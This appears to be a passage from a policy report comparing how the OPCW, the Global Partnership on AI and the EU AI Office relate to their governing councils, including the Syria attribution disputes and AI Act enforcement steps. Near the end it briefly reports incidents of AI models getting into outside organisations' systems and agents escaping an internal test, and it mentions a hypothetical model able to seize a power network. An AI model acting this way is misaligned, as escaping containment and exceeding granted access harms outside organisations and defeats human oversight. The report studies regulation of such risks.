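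Bustani argued that the Conference had given in to political pressure and that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He said the Convention lets the Conference appoint a Director-General but has no provision for dismissing one. The decision gave "lack of confidence" as its only reason, which he considered too vague to answer. Outside the tribunal, he has said that the United States wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, which might have put inspectors there in the months before the American invasion.

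The OPCW replied that the loss of confidence in Bustani put the whole organisation at risk, which was reason enough to dismiss him. It said some states had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. Bustani answered that the members had later needed just two months to find his replacement. The OPCW also argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the Conference's decision was political.

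The tribunal disagreed, holding that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the motives are political, and that the Conference had given "extremely vague" reasons. If the states that appoint a Director-General could remove him whenever they liked, he would be open to political pressure throughout his term. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had been given no such hearing, and they set the decision aside. They awarded him his pay up to May 2005 and 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had asked for a million, which he meant to spend on the OPCW's aid to developing countries.

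They did not decide whether he had managed the organisation badly or whether, as he claimed, the United States had caused a misuse of authority. He may have been both a poor manager and the victim of a political campaign.

Bustani had not asked for his job back, so his successor stayed. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the ruling, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. The tribunal could compensate Bustani for his lost contract, but by then his successor had been running the Secretariat for a year. All member states shared the cost of the damages, so the government that had pushed hardest for his removal paid only part of it. A future Director-General can expect a court to treat a dismissal like this as unlawful, but he can still expect to lose his job.

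### A team to name the culprits in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The attacks continued, although the Secretariat oversaw the destruction of what Syria had declared, including 27 production facilities, as its monthly report on Syria from May 2026 (OPCW (2026)) confirms.

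A Fact-Finding Mission from the Secretariat investigated only whether anyone had used toxic chemicals, while a separate team run jointly by the UN and the OPCW investigated who had used them. The joint team's mandate ended in November 2017, after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension in the Security Council. Western governments then took the problem to the OPCW's Conference, where Russia has one vote and no veto. In June 2018, a special session of the Conference gave the Secretariat the task of identifying the perpetrators, over Russia's opposition.

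The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which tries to find out who used a chemical weapon in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has established that one was used. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) describes the team's first report, from April 2020, on three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital.

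Three months later the Council also concluded from the report that Syria's declaration must have been false, since a state that had declared and destroyed its whole arsenal could not have dropped sarin in 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Al-Lataminah attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things.

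On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. By then the team had also reported on a 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqib, which Anadolu Agency (2026) lists with Al-Lataminah as a ground for the suspension. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among those that voted against. The OPCW had never imposed this penalty before. It could not expel Syria because the Convention forbids taking away a state's membership. Expulsion would also have released Syria from its obligations.

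Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations calls the team "illegitimate" and says that Western countries pushed through the decisions on attribution in violation of the Convention. It thinks the Secretariat should keep to "purely technical functions". The Convention's text gives this view some support. Article IX sets out a detailed procedure for deciding whether a state has broken the rules, in which inspectors determine the facts and the Council considers whether they amount to non-compliance. The drafters did not mention a standing team to name the guilty party. On this view, states that wanted one should have amended the Convention, which is much harder than winning a vote.

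Supporters of the team can point to Article VIII, which allows the Conference to decide on any matter within the Convention's scope, including the Secretariat's powers, and requires the Secretariat to carry out functions the Conference delegates to it. Seven months before the vote, the International Peace Institute (2017) had already written that the OPCW could in certain cases investigate under Article IX whether a specific member had used chemical weapons.

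The supporters have the better legal argument, I would say, were the question only who may assign work to the Secretariat.

Russia's point about the line between finding facts and passing judgment is harder to dismiss. The Convention bans every use of chemical weapons, so once the staff conclude that a state's air force dropped sarin, the Council has almost nothing left to judge except the penalty. The team's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also well below that of a criminal court.

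Russia's charge of bias is weaker, because in 2024 the team attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack on the town of Marea to Islamic State, which was fighting the Syrian government.

### Douma

The hardest argument about the Secretariat's work concerns Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels held until April 2018. On 7 April that year, dozens of people died there in an apparent gas attack. A week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites, so any finding would also reflect on those three governments.

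In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Two inspectors who had worked on the case disagreed. One had written an engineering assessment, later leaked, which judged that the two gas cylinders found at the scene were more likely placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The other objected that managers had edited doubts out of an earlier draft, including doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. Bustani, long out of office, publicly supported calls to give the dissenters a hearing. Russia goes further than the inspectors and says the report involved forgery.

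Fernando Arias, the Director-General at the time, stood by the report. He said that the two men had played limited parts in the investigation and had not seen much of the evidence, because most of the analysis took place after their involvement ended. An inquiry he had ordered found that they had breached confidentiality. In January 2023 the attribution team published its own investigation of Douma. It had considered and rejected the possibility that someone had staged the scene. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people.

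The later investigation makes the dissenters' explanation much less likely, because its team had more evidence and tested the staging theory directly. It doesn't settle whether managers treated the two inspectors fairly in 2018. The team belonged to the Secretariat whose work was in dispute, so governments that distrusted the original report had little reason to trust the new one.

Member states had received a single conclusion, and most of them learned of the disagreement from leaks. The Secretariat could have published the engineering assessment along with its reasons for rejecting it. Syria's allies would have quoted the dissent, but they quoted it anyway once it leaked, and could also accuse the OPCW of hiding it.

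### After Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Arias visited Damascus two months later, and the new authorities accepted all of the OPCW's mandates, including the attribution team's. Inspectors could now visit suspected sites, take samples and interview people who had worked on the weapons. In July 2025 Arias told the Council that the Fact-Finding Mission was examining more than 16 reported incidents (OPCW, 2025).

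The Secretariat has now been able to check its old conclusions in Syria, which investigators can seldom do in a country they have accused. It had said for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and it was right. It now has reason to suspect about 100 locations beyond the 26 declared. In May 2026 its teams found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in June Syria amended its declaration. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition reported that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. A Syrian minister said his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

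These discoveries are weaker evidence of who carried out particular attacks. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) argues that the discovery of hexamine supports the earlier findings on sarin, because investigators had identified it as a stabiliser in the government's sarin. Hexamine also has ordinary industrial uses, so it is supporting evidence at most. The Russian mission says that Syria's good relations with the OPCW do not make the attribution decisions lawful. It is right on that narrow point, because a body can reach a true finding without having the authority to make it.

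The new government also wanted its voting rights back. Under the 2021 decision, the suspension would last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure the Council had demanded, so the technical staff controlled when the penalty ended. The Conference changed this in November 2025. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) records the Conference's decision to let the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and its statement that this set no precedent.

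The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) credits Qatar's consultations with building the agreement, and 66 other states co-sponsored the text. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the Secretariat's 26 questions about Syria's weapons were still open ten days before the decision. Also on 9 July, the Council approved a plan for destroying weapons at Al-Qutayfah and arrangements for inspecting two storage sites.

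The governments had good reasons to replace a technical test with a political judgement. Keeping the old test would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's lies, possibly for years, and some of the 26 questions may never have an answer. But the next suspended state can also ask for its rights back before it has met the conditions, despite what the Conference wrote about precedents.

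### What the votes gained and cost

If the OPCW had insisted on consensus, Russia could have prevented both the creation of the attribution team and the suspension of Syria. Because members could decide by vote, there is now a public record of who was responsible for several attacks, and UN investigators can use the evidence behind it. But Assad ignored the Council's deadline and then the suspension, and inspectors got the access they wanted only after a rebel army had taken Damascus.

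Russia has meanwhile lost its place on the Council. According to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, Russia received 65 votes in 2023, one fewer than it needed. It failed again in each of the next three years, and in November 2026 it got only 46, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. The arguments over Syria can't explain all of this, because Russia had also invaded Ukraine in 2022. But Russia, which has a large chemical industry and has long objected to the Secretariat's work, now has no vote in the body that supervises the Secretariat.

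Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026) that countries with shared military interests now hold more than a third of the Council's seats and can change the Convention as they wish. That share is enough to block a Council decision on a matter of substance, but far too small to pass one. Russia has not given up on the Secretariat altogether. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* reports that Russia asked the staff in July 2025 for help investigating alleged Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals.

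Voting has not protected the Secretariat's income either. The OPCW's members pay on the UN scale, and a state that falls two years behind loses its vote, but about 20 million euros, a quarter of the budget, was still unpaid by November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias in July, asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December. The Secretariat also relies on donations for its work in Syria. Britain, one of the strongest supporters of attribution, has given £3.5 million to a Syria trust fund since Assad fell, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Such donations pay for inspections that everyone now wants, but they also give Russia another reason to call the work Western.

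The next dispute over attribution is likely to concern Russia itself. In November 2026, after OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using riot-control agents in battle, which the Convention forbids. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that they also want the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia denies using illegal munitions. Any of the 34 could demand a challenge inspection of a site under Russian control, which the Council could block only if 31 members voted against it within 12 hours. They have instead asked the Secretariat to investigate, which would mean that the accusation came from the OPCW.

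## The Global Partnership on AI: a ministerial council with separate expert centres

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) has come as close as any AI body to pairing a council of ministers with a technical arm. Its first four years show that the two may have little to do with each other if ministers don't have to respond to the experts. GPAI gives advice and runs practical projects. Its experts can't inspect anything, and they don't test frontier models, a job some governments have given to their own AI safety institutes. GPAI has never had to accuse a government of anything, and no member had much reason to fear what the experts might find, so the case can't show how ministers would treat a finding that hurt one of them.

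### A climate panel for AI

In 2018, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and Canada's prime minister at the time, Justin Trudeau, announced plans for an international AI panel. They wanted to model it on the UN's climate science panel, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. An early draft, the French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, would have had participating countries "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions, though ministers could still have disagreed with the experts.

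The United States at first opposed the panel, fearing it would set rigid standards, but joined in May 2020, partly to counter China's influence over the technology. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) reports that the Trump administration had the name changed to avoid association with the climate panel. The administration also supported putting the secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries that had already published principles for AI. GPAI started work in June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union as members.

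GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) omits the early promise to advance the experts' conclusions. Under these rules, ministers welcome and discuss the experts' work and may issue recommendations based on it "when appropriate". Membership creates no legal obligations.

### Who sat where

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes a single Council of ministers. By November 2022 the Council met in two formats, and GPAI had these parts:

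- The Ministerial Council brought together ministers or deputy ministers from every member once a year. It admitted new members and approved the themes for the experts' work.
- The Executive Council consisted of officials from every member and met three times a year. It approved projects and the budget, and appointed the experts.
- The Steering Committee had six government representatives and six experts, who drew up the yearly work plan together. In 2021 it had five government representatives and six others.
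- The Multistakeholder Experts Group was the assembly of all the experts, 100 to 150 people from universities, companies, trade unions and elsewhere. Each government could nominate three, and others could put themselves forward. They served as individuals, without pay, for six to eight hours a month.
- Expert support centres in Montréal and Paris organised the experts' working groups. The Montréal centre, CEIMIA, looked after responsible AI and data governance. The Paris one, at the French research institute Inria, had the future of work and innovation. In December 2023 the members chose a third centre, at the Japanese institute NICT in Tokyo, for work on generative AI.
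- The secretariat at the OECD served the Council and the Steering Committee. The rules kept it out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work.

GPAI therefore had one staff for the governments and others for the experts. Unlike the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, it had no single director to take the technical work to the council. The two sides met mainly in the Steering Committee, where a contested decision required a two-thirds majority, or eight votes if all twelve members took part, so neither the governments nor the experts could win a vote alone.

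### From a proposal to the ministers

Each year the experts suggested themes, and the government due to chair the Council next turned them into a proposal. The Executive Council revised the proposal and the ministers approved it. The working groups then proposed projects, which the Steering Committee assembled into a work plan for the Executive Council to approve.

Each project had at least three expert leaders, all of whom had to approve the result. Governments could comment on drafts but could not veto the text, which was published as the experts' own view and stood even if ministers ignored it.

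Approval of a project did not include funding. Members split the cost of the secretariat equally, at €54,000 each in 2024, according to the merger plan from that June (GPAI, 2024). Canada and France paid for their own centres, and Canada had promised up to C$15 million over five years. A project that needed more money had to find a sponsor, usually a government interested in the subject. If the contribution was large, the centre had to tell the other members in advance, and any one of them could stop the collaboration by objecting. A single government could therefore block a project's outside funding more easily than the project itself.

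Singapore paid C$1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data together without showing it to each other. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) records that the project delivered an introductory technical demonstration in the year to March 2024, and describes the project as the first multilateral collaboration to demonstrate the technology. In the same year CEIMIA ran seven sessions at GPAI's summit in New Delhi, where experts and their partners could promote their projects. Ministers' formal role in such projects was to approve the theme beforehand and welcome the result.

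Britain gave C$3.3 million for work on data justice, which concerns who gains and loses from data collection, and on data trusts, which manage data on others' behalf. The experts produced tools for assessing data justice and putting it into practice, partly for poorer countries. CEIMIA advertised the project in 76 social media posts, which it says made about 24,000 impressions. That is a small audience for a project of this cost, and the figure doesn't show whether any government used the tools.

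CEIMIA supported 28 projects in its first three years. It contributed C$3.5 million of its own money and raised more than C$7.7 million from others, including C$5.4 million from Britain. Experts with good ideas that interested neither Britain nor Singapore had fewer places to seek funding.

### The case against the founders, and for them

Brookings argues that Canada and France built GPAI because they wanted an institution of their own, and used the OECD for convenience. Because their two centres organised all the substantive work, the other members felt that GPAI belonged to the founders. Brookings also attributes the shortage of project money to the separate centres, since governments can rarely give money to one another. However, Britain and Singapore funded CEIMIA, a non-profit organisation, so this obstacle was weaker than Brookings suggests.

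The complaint about the secretariat's budget is stronger. To attract members, the founders let them expect small, voluntary or in-kind contributions, which led to staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. At €54,000 each, GPAI's 29 members would have provided less than €1.6 million for the secretariat, though the centres had their own funding.

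The most damaging problem was a disagreement over the experts' role. Many had joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that governments should make policy, at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The 2022 rules encouraged both views. They required GPAI to concentrate on applying AI principles and leave high-level policy alone, but also to assess scientific information on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", which is how the climate panel describes its own work. According to Brookings, the confusion frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful results.

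The OECD, which ran GPAI's secretariat, also had its own network of AI experts. They helped it produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a method for tracking AI incidents, all of which governments could use. Experts who wanted their work to have some effect had good reason to join the OECD's network, so the OECD was competing with GPAI for the same people.

The founders' best defence is that they put up money before others had committed any. At the launch, Canada had announced its C$15 million, but the other 14 members had not said what they would give. GPAI also nearly doubled its membership in four years, adding countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, and even Brookings calls this an impressive diplomatic achievement. CEIMIA reports 203 international partnerships, 35 of them with organisations in poorer countries, and says it met or exceeded all its targets.

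But CEIMIA set those targets, and one of its five strategic objectives was to showcase AI expertise from Quebec and the rest of Canada. Canadian experts or organisations took part in 56 per cent of the projects it supported. A government that pays for a centre can reasonably expect something like this, but it also gave the other members reason to wonder whom the centre was working for. The chair of CEIMIA's board in 2024 also led AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, which would have been a serious conflict of interest if the centre had tested AI models.

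### Two days for the ministers

The agreement under which the OECD hosted the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a new one but failed, so they extended the old one by six months. A working group, which initially had 18 members, then offered two choices. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's own work on AI. On 7 March 2024 the Executive Council chose the merger.

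Macron and Trudeau discussed GPAI privately at the G7 summit in Italy that June, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024). On 26 June the Executive Council approved the final merger plan and sent it to the ministers, who had until 28 June to comment. Silence would count as approval. GPAI's rules normally allowed two weeks for written objections, though the chair could shorten the period. The ministers were GPAI's highest authority, but on the biggest decision in its history their officials settled the plan and gave them two days to object. The OECD (2024) announced the merger at the New Delhi summit of 3 and 4 July.

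| | Before the merger | Under the merger plan |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 | 44 |
| Contested decisions | Usually a two-thirds vote | Consensus |
| Who drafts reports | The experts | The OECD secretariat, in consultation with experts |
| Who approves them | The experts leading the project | The Plenary, made up of all members |
| Experts' role in steering | Half the seats, with votes | Seats on a group that prepares decisions but takes none |
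| Yearly fee | €54,000 | €20,000 for countries outside the OECD; the rest pay through the OECD's budget |

Officials from all the member governments meet at least twice a year in the Plenary, which now sets the agenda, adopts the work programme and decides on new members. The ministers' Council gives general direction and endorses what the Plenary has done. The secretariat, which once had to stay out of the experts' work, now drafts the outline of a report and then the report itself, which gives it a good deal of influence over what the Plenary discusses.

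The experts lost most of their independence over anything that carries GPAI's name. Before the merger, only the experts could change their report. Now it needs the consent of every government. They can still work more freely on "associated projects", which have a separate brand and which the partnership's budget doesn't fund. Members get three weeks to comment on a proposal for one of these projects.

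In return, the experts have more direct access to policymakers. Brookings expects their work to feed directly into OECD recommendations, which the old GPAI had no power to write. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, said the merger gave the effort "an institutional home" and would make joining cheaper for developing countries. Both claims are plausible, and the second can be checked against the fees. The plan promised all members "equal footing", but GPAI's budget is part of the OECD's, which only OECD members adopt. India and Brazil therefore have an equal say in the Plenary but no vote on the final budget.

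### What the merged partnership has done

At the June 2025 Plenary, delegates discussed chapters on agriculture, health and mobility from a study of the EU's plan for AI. The OECD wrote the study under an agreement with the European Commission and took account of the delegates' comments. The November Plenary covered AI agents, computing power and the measurement of AI, according to *CEIMIA in Action* (Le Peuch, 2026). These topics are closer to governments' current concerns than much of the earlier project work, but they are still subjects for study and discussion.

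The centres kept their own projects. On 28 and 29 May 2025 the Tokyo centre hosted a workshop for more than 170 experts, officials and others, which OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community’s Innovation Workshop* describes as a place to develop project ideas. Two of the nine associated projects in the centres' plan for 2026 built on the workshop, according to OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. One aims to develop datasets and models that reflect more languages and cultures, and the other will collect and test good practices in using and governing AI on an open website. The merger plan did not require either project to go to the ministers. In November 2025 the centres presented their results and coming projects to the Plenary's delegates.

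Expansion has been slow. The merger was supposed to bring in more developing countries, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions that Morocco decided to join after the ministers met in Belgrade in December 2024. Morocco is not among the 44 members listed in OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Admitting a new member now requires the consent of all existing members, whereas two-thirds was previously enough.

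The centres' own governments also still fund them and decide what they do after the merger. In May 2026, 75 officials and experts met in Brazil to propose the next round of projects, on subjects such as AI literacy and control over data. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) notes that these subjects reflect Canadian priorities, and quotes CEIMIA's director, Sophie Fallaha, as saying that the centre intends to align its future work with Canada's coming AI strategy.

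## The European Union: the AI Office, the AI Board and the scientific panel

The AI Office, a technical unit of the European Union, can demand access to general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents. A company that refuses risks a fine. No other technical unit that works for a group of governments has such legal power over developers of these models. The experts of the Global Partnership on AI, for example, could publish reports but could not make a company hand over a model.

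The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an AI Board of member states and a scientific panel of independent experts. This formal structure is similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, but the Board only advises. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the decisions about general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office is part of the Commission.

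*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls the system a hybrid because the Commission and the member states share the work. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI products, while the Commission alone enforces those for general-purpose models. The duties of developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later.

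Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft and hacking. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate equally capable models trained with less computation.

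### Who belongs to what

The Office has no legal existence of its own. Every mention of it in the Act legally means the Commission (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*). The Commission must entrust enforcement against model developers to the Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*), but it remains free to organise its own departments. It could move the Office's staff or replace its head without asking any government.

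The College of 27 commissioners, one from each member state, heads the Commission. Governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them as a group, but once in office they may not take instructions from any government. They decide by majority, which takes 14 votes, and can delegate routine decisions to a single commissioner. Henna Virkkunen of Finland is the commissioner responsible for AI. The College is the political organ, although its members don't represent their countries. EU governments have therefore handed over the judgement on compliance as well as the technical finding, whereas the members of the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies kept the compliance judgement for themselves.

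The Board represents the member states' governments. Under *Article 65* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, each member state sends one representative, and one of them chairs the Board. The Office attends without a vote, but it provides the Board's secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board's task is to "advise and assist", according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It can write opinions on its own initiative, including on how the Commission enforces the rules for models, but the Commission doesn't have to follow them.

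The scientific panel is the newest of these bodies. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members to two-year terms on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). Most of them are academics. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland, and the members include Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

The panel's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. The Commission can dismiss them only if they resign or break the rules on independence and confidentiality, so an unwelcome opinion is no ground for removal. It has several milder means of influence:

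- It chooses the members and decides whether to renew their terms.
- It appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation.
- The Office and the Commission's research service provide the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to its rules of procedure.
- It pays experts only for tasks the Office has asked for. A member who spends a month preparing an alert on their own initiative does it for nothing.

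### From an alert to a fine

Suppose a company puts a model on the European market that can take over a power company's control network, as the model in the invented case at the start could. University researchers discover this and tell a member of the scientific panel.

Article 90 lets the panel send the Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. The panel needs only a reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members may prepare an alert without anyone's permission, but a majority of the whole panel, 31 of 60, must approve it. Neither the company nor its government can block an alert, which must set out the facts and the reasons and name a contact at the company.

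If the experts want to see the company's own test results first, they need the Commission, which can demand documents on their behalf. A third of the members, or 20, must authorise the request, and the expert leading the task must show that the work is impossible without the documents. The Office has two weeks to decide and may refuse, for instance to protect trade secrets. If it agrees, only the lead expert and two colleagues may read the documents. The other 57 members would have to rely on their account when voting on an alert.

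Once the alert arrives, the Office has two weeks to start a measure or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks begin only when the panel answers. The Office must tell the Board before it acts, and the Board may give the Commission an opinion. The Board could find it hard to do so in time, since its first three meetings were about three months apart. It first met on 10 September 2024, and the European Commission lists the next two meetings for 10 December and 24 March.

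An alert does not by itself restrict a model, and nothing happens automatically if the Office misses its deadline. The model stays on sale in the meantime, because developers don't need the Commission's approval to release one. The Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require reasons when it closes an alert.

If the Office takes up the case, it will probably begin by asking the company for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the company to supply its documentation and anything else needed to check compliance. It can do this without an alert and without consulting the Board. The company faces a fine if it fails to comply or gives a misleading answer.

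The Office can then examine the model itself. This is the only step at which it must consult the Board, but it can go ahead if the Board disagrees. Article 92 allows an evaluation if the company's information was not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission may ask for access through an API (the interface that software developers use) or by other technical means, "including source code". It can hire outside experts, including panel members, to do the testing.

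The director in the invented case could ask for a version of the model without its safeguards, but not demand it. The wording of Article 92 seems broad enough for the Commission to demand one, though no court has ruled on this. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it but would still know no more about the model.

If the tests instead confirm the danger, the Commission can "request" measures under *Article 93*, from extra safeguards to a restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. A company that ignores the request can be fined. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A company facing these measures can offer its own commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

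The last step is a fine, which Article 101 caps at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its defence. The company can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

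| Step | Who decides | Role of the AI Board | Position of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | The panel, by 31 votes of 60 | None | No say |
| Response to the alert | The Office, within two weeks | The Office informs it before acting; it may give an opinion | No say |
| Request for information | The Commission | The Office informs it in a case that began with an alert | Must answer |
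| Evaluation of the model | The Office | The Office must consult it | Must give access |
| Safeguards, restriction or recall | The Commission | The Office informs it in a case that began with an alert | Can offer commitments |
| Fine | The Commission | The Commission informs it "as appropriate" | Can defend itself, then go to court |

Governments cannot block any of these steps, even if all 27 agree. Their binding vote comes earlier, when a committee of member states votes on the Commission's detailed rules for evaluations and fines. The committee can reject the rules by a large enough majority. The Commission has held a consultation on a draft, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. A government that wants to protect a company at home can press for more cautious procedures for everyone, but once a case has begun it can only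 lobby the commissioners.

### What the Office has done with its powers

The Office gained the power to use this procedure on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. (In EU usage, GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, not the Global Partnership.) *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, in the law bulletin Mondaq, gives 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, is more likely to have seen the letters.

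Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already in use. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing the replies and that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

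Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company has no duty to answer a simple request about the AI products that the Office supervises, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 makes no such exception for model developers, who "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. A developer that treated the letters as optional because of their title would therefore be taking a risk.

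At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen said the Office had questioned OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient.

Lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties apply to models a company places on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agents got out during an internal test. According to Arab48, Virkkunen holds that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the courts took the narrower view, the Office could question a company about a model on sale but not about a more dangerous one still in its laboratory.

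No qualified alert from the panel is publicly known, nor is any formal evaluation, order or fine. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. An alert about the summer's incidents would have given the Office little new information, since it was already asking about them. Alerts matter more for risks that the Office has missed or would prefer not to pursue. Outsiders might never hear of an alert, because panel members must not disclose confidential information.

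The shortage of formal decisions is partly deliberate. The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Mätzler, who saw the earlier supervision from the developers' side, found it very cooperative. In informal talks, engineers may admit to a weakness that their lawyers would keep out of a formal reply. But outsiders can't tell whether private talks have made a model safer or only postponed a dispute.

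The Office has also made it easier for others to bring it information. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report a suspected breach through a channel the Commission described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026). Whistleblowers have a separate tool, and national authorities can ask the Commission to act. None of these routes requires one government to accuse another, as a challenge inspection for chemical weapons does.

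### Staff, money and machines

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Only some of them deal with the risks of advanced models, because the Office also works on robotics, research funding and the adoption of AI in European industry. To get expertise it lacked, the Office offered outside contractors about €9 million for work on evaluating dangerous capabilities.

The Office is funded from the EU budget, which the member states and the European Parliament adopt together. It doesn't charge the developers it supervises, and unlike the chemical weapons agency it doesn't depend on each government paying its dues on time. No single country can cut off its funding, but the Office has to compete with the Commission's other priorities.

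In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, added a sentence to the Act requiring that the Office receive "adequate resources" for enforcement. The sentence begins "Without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the budget negotiators can still decide what is adequate. The Office's workload has also grown. According to Mondaq, it now oversees AI products that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

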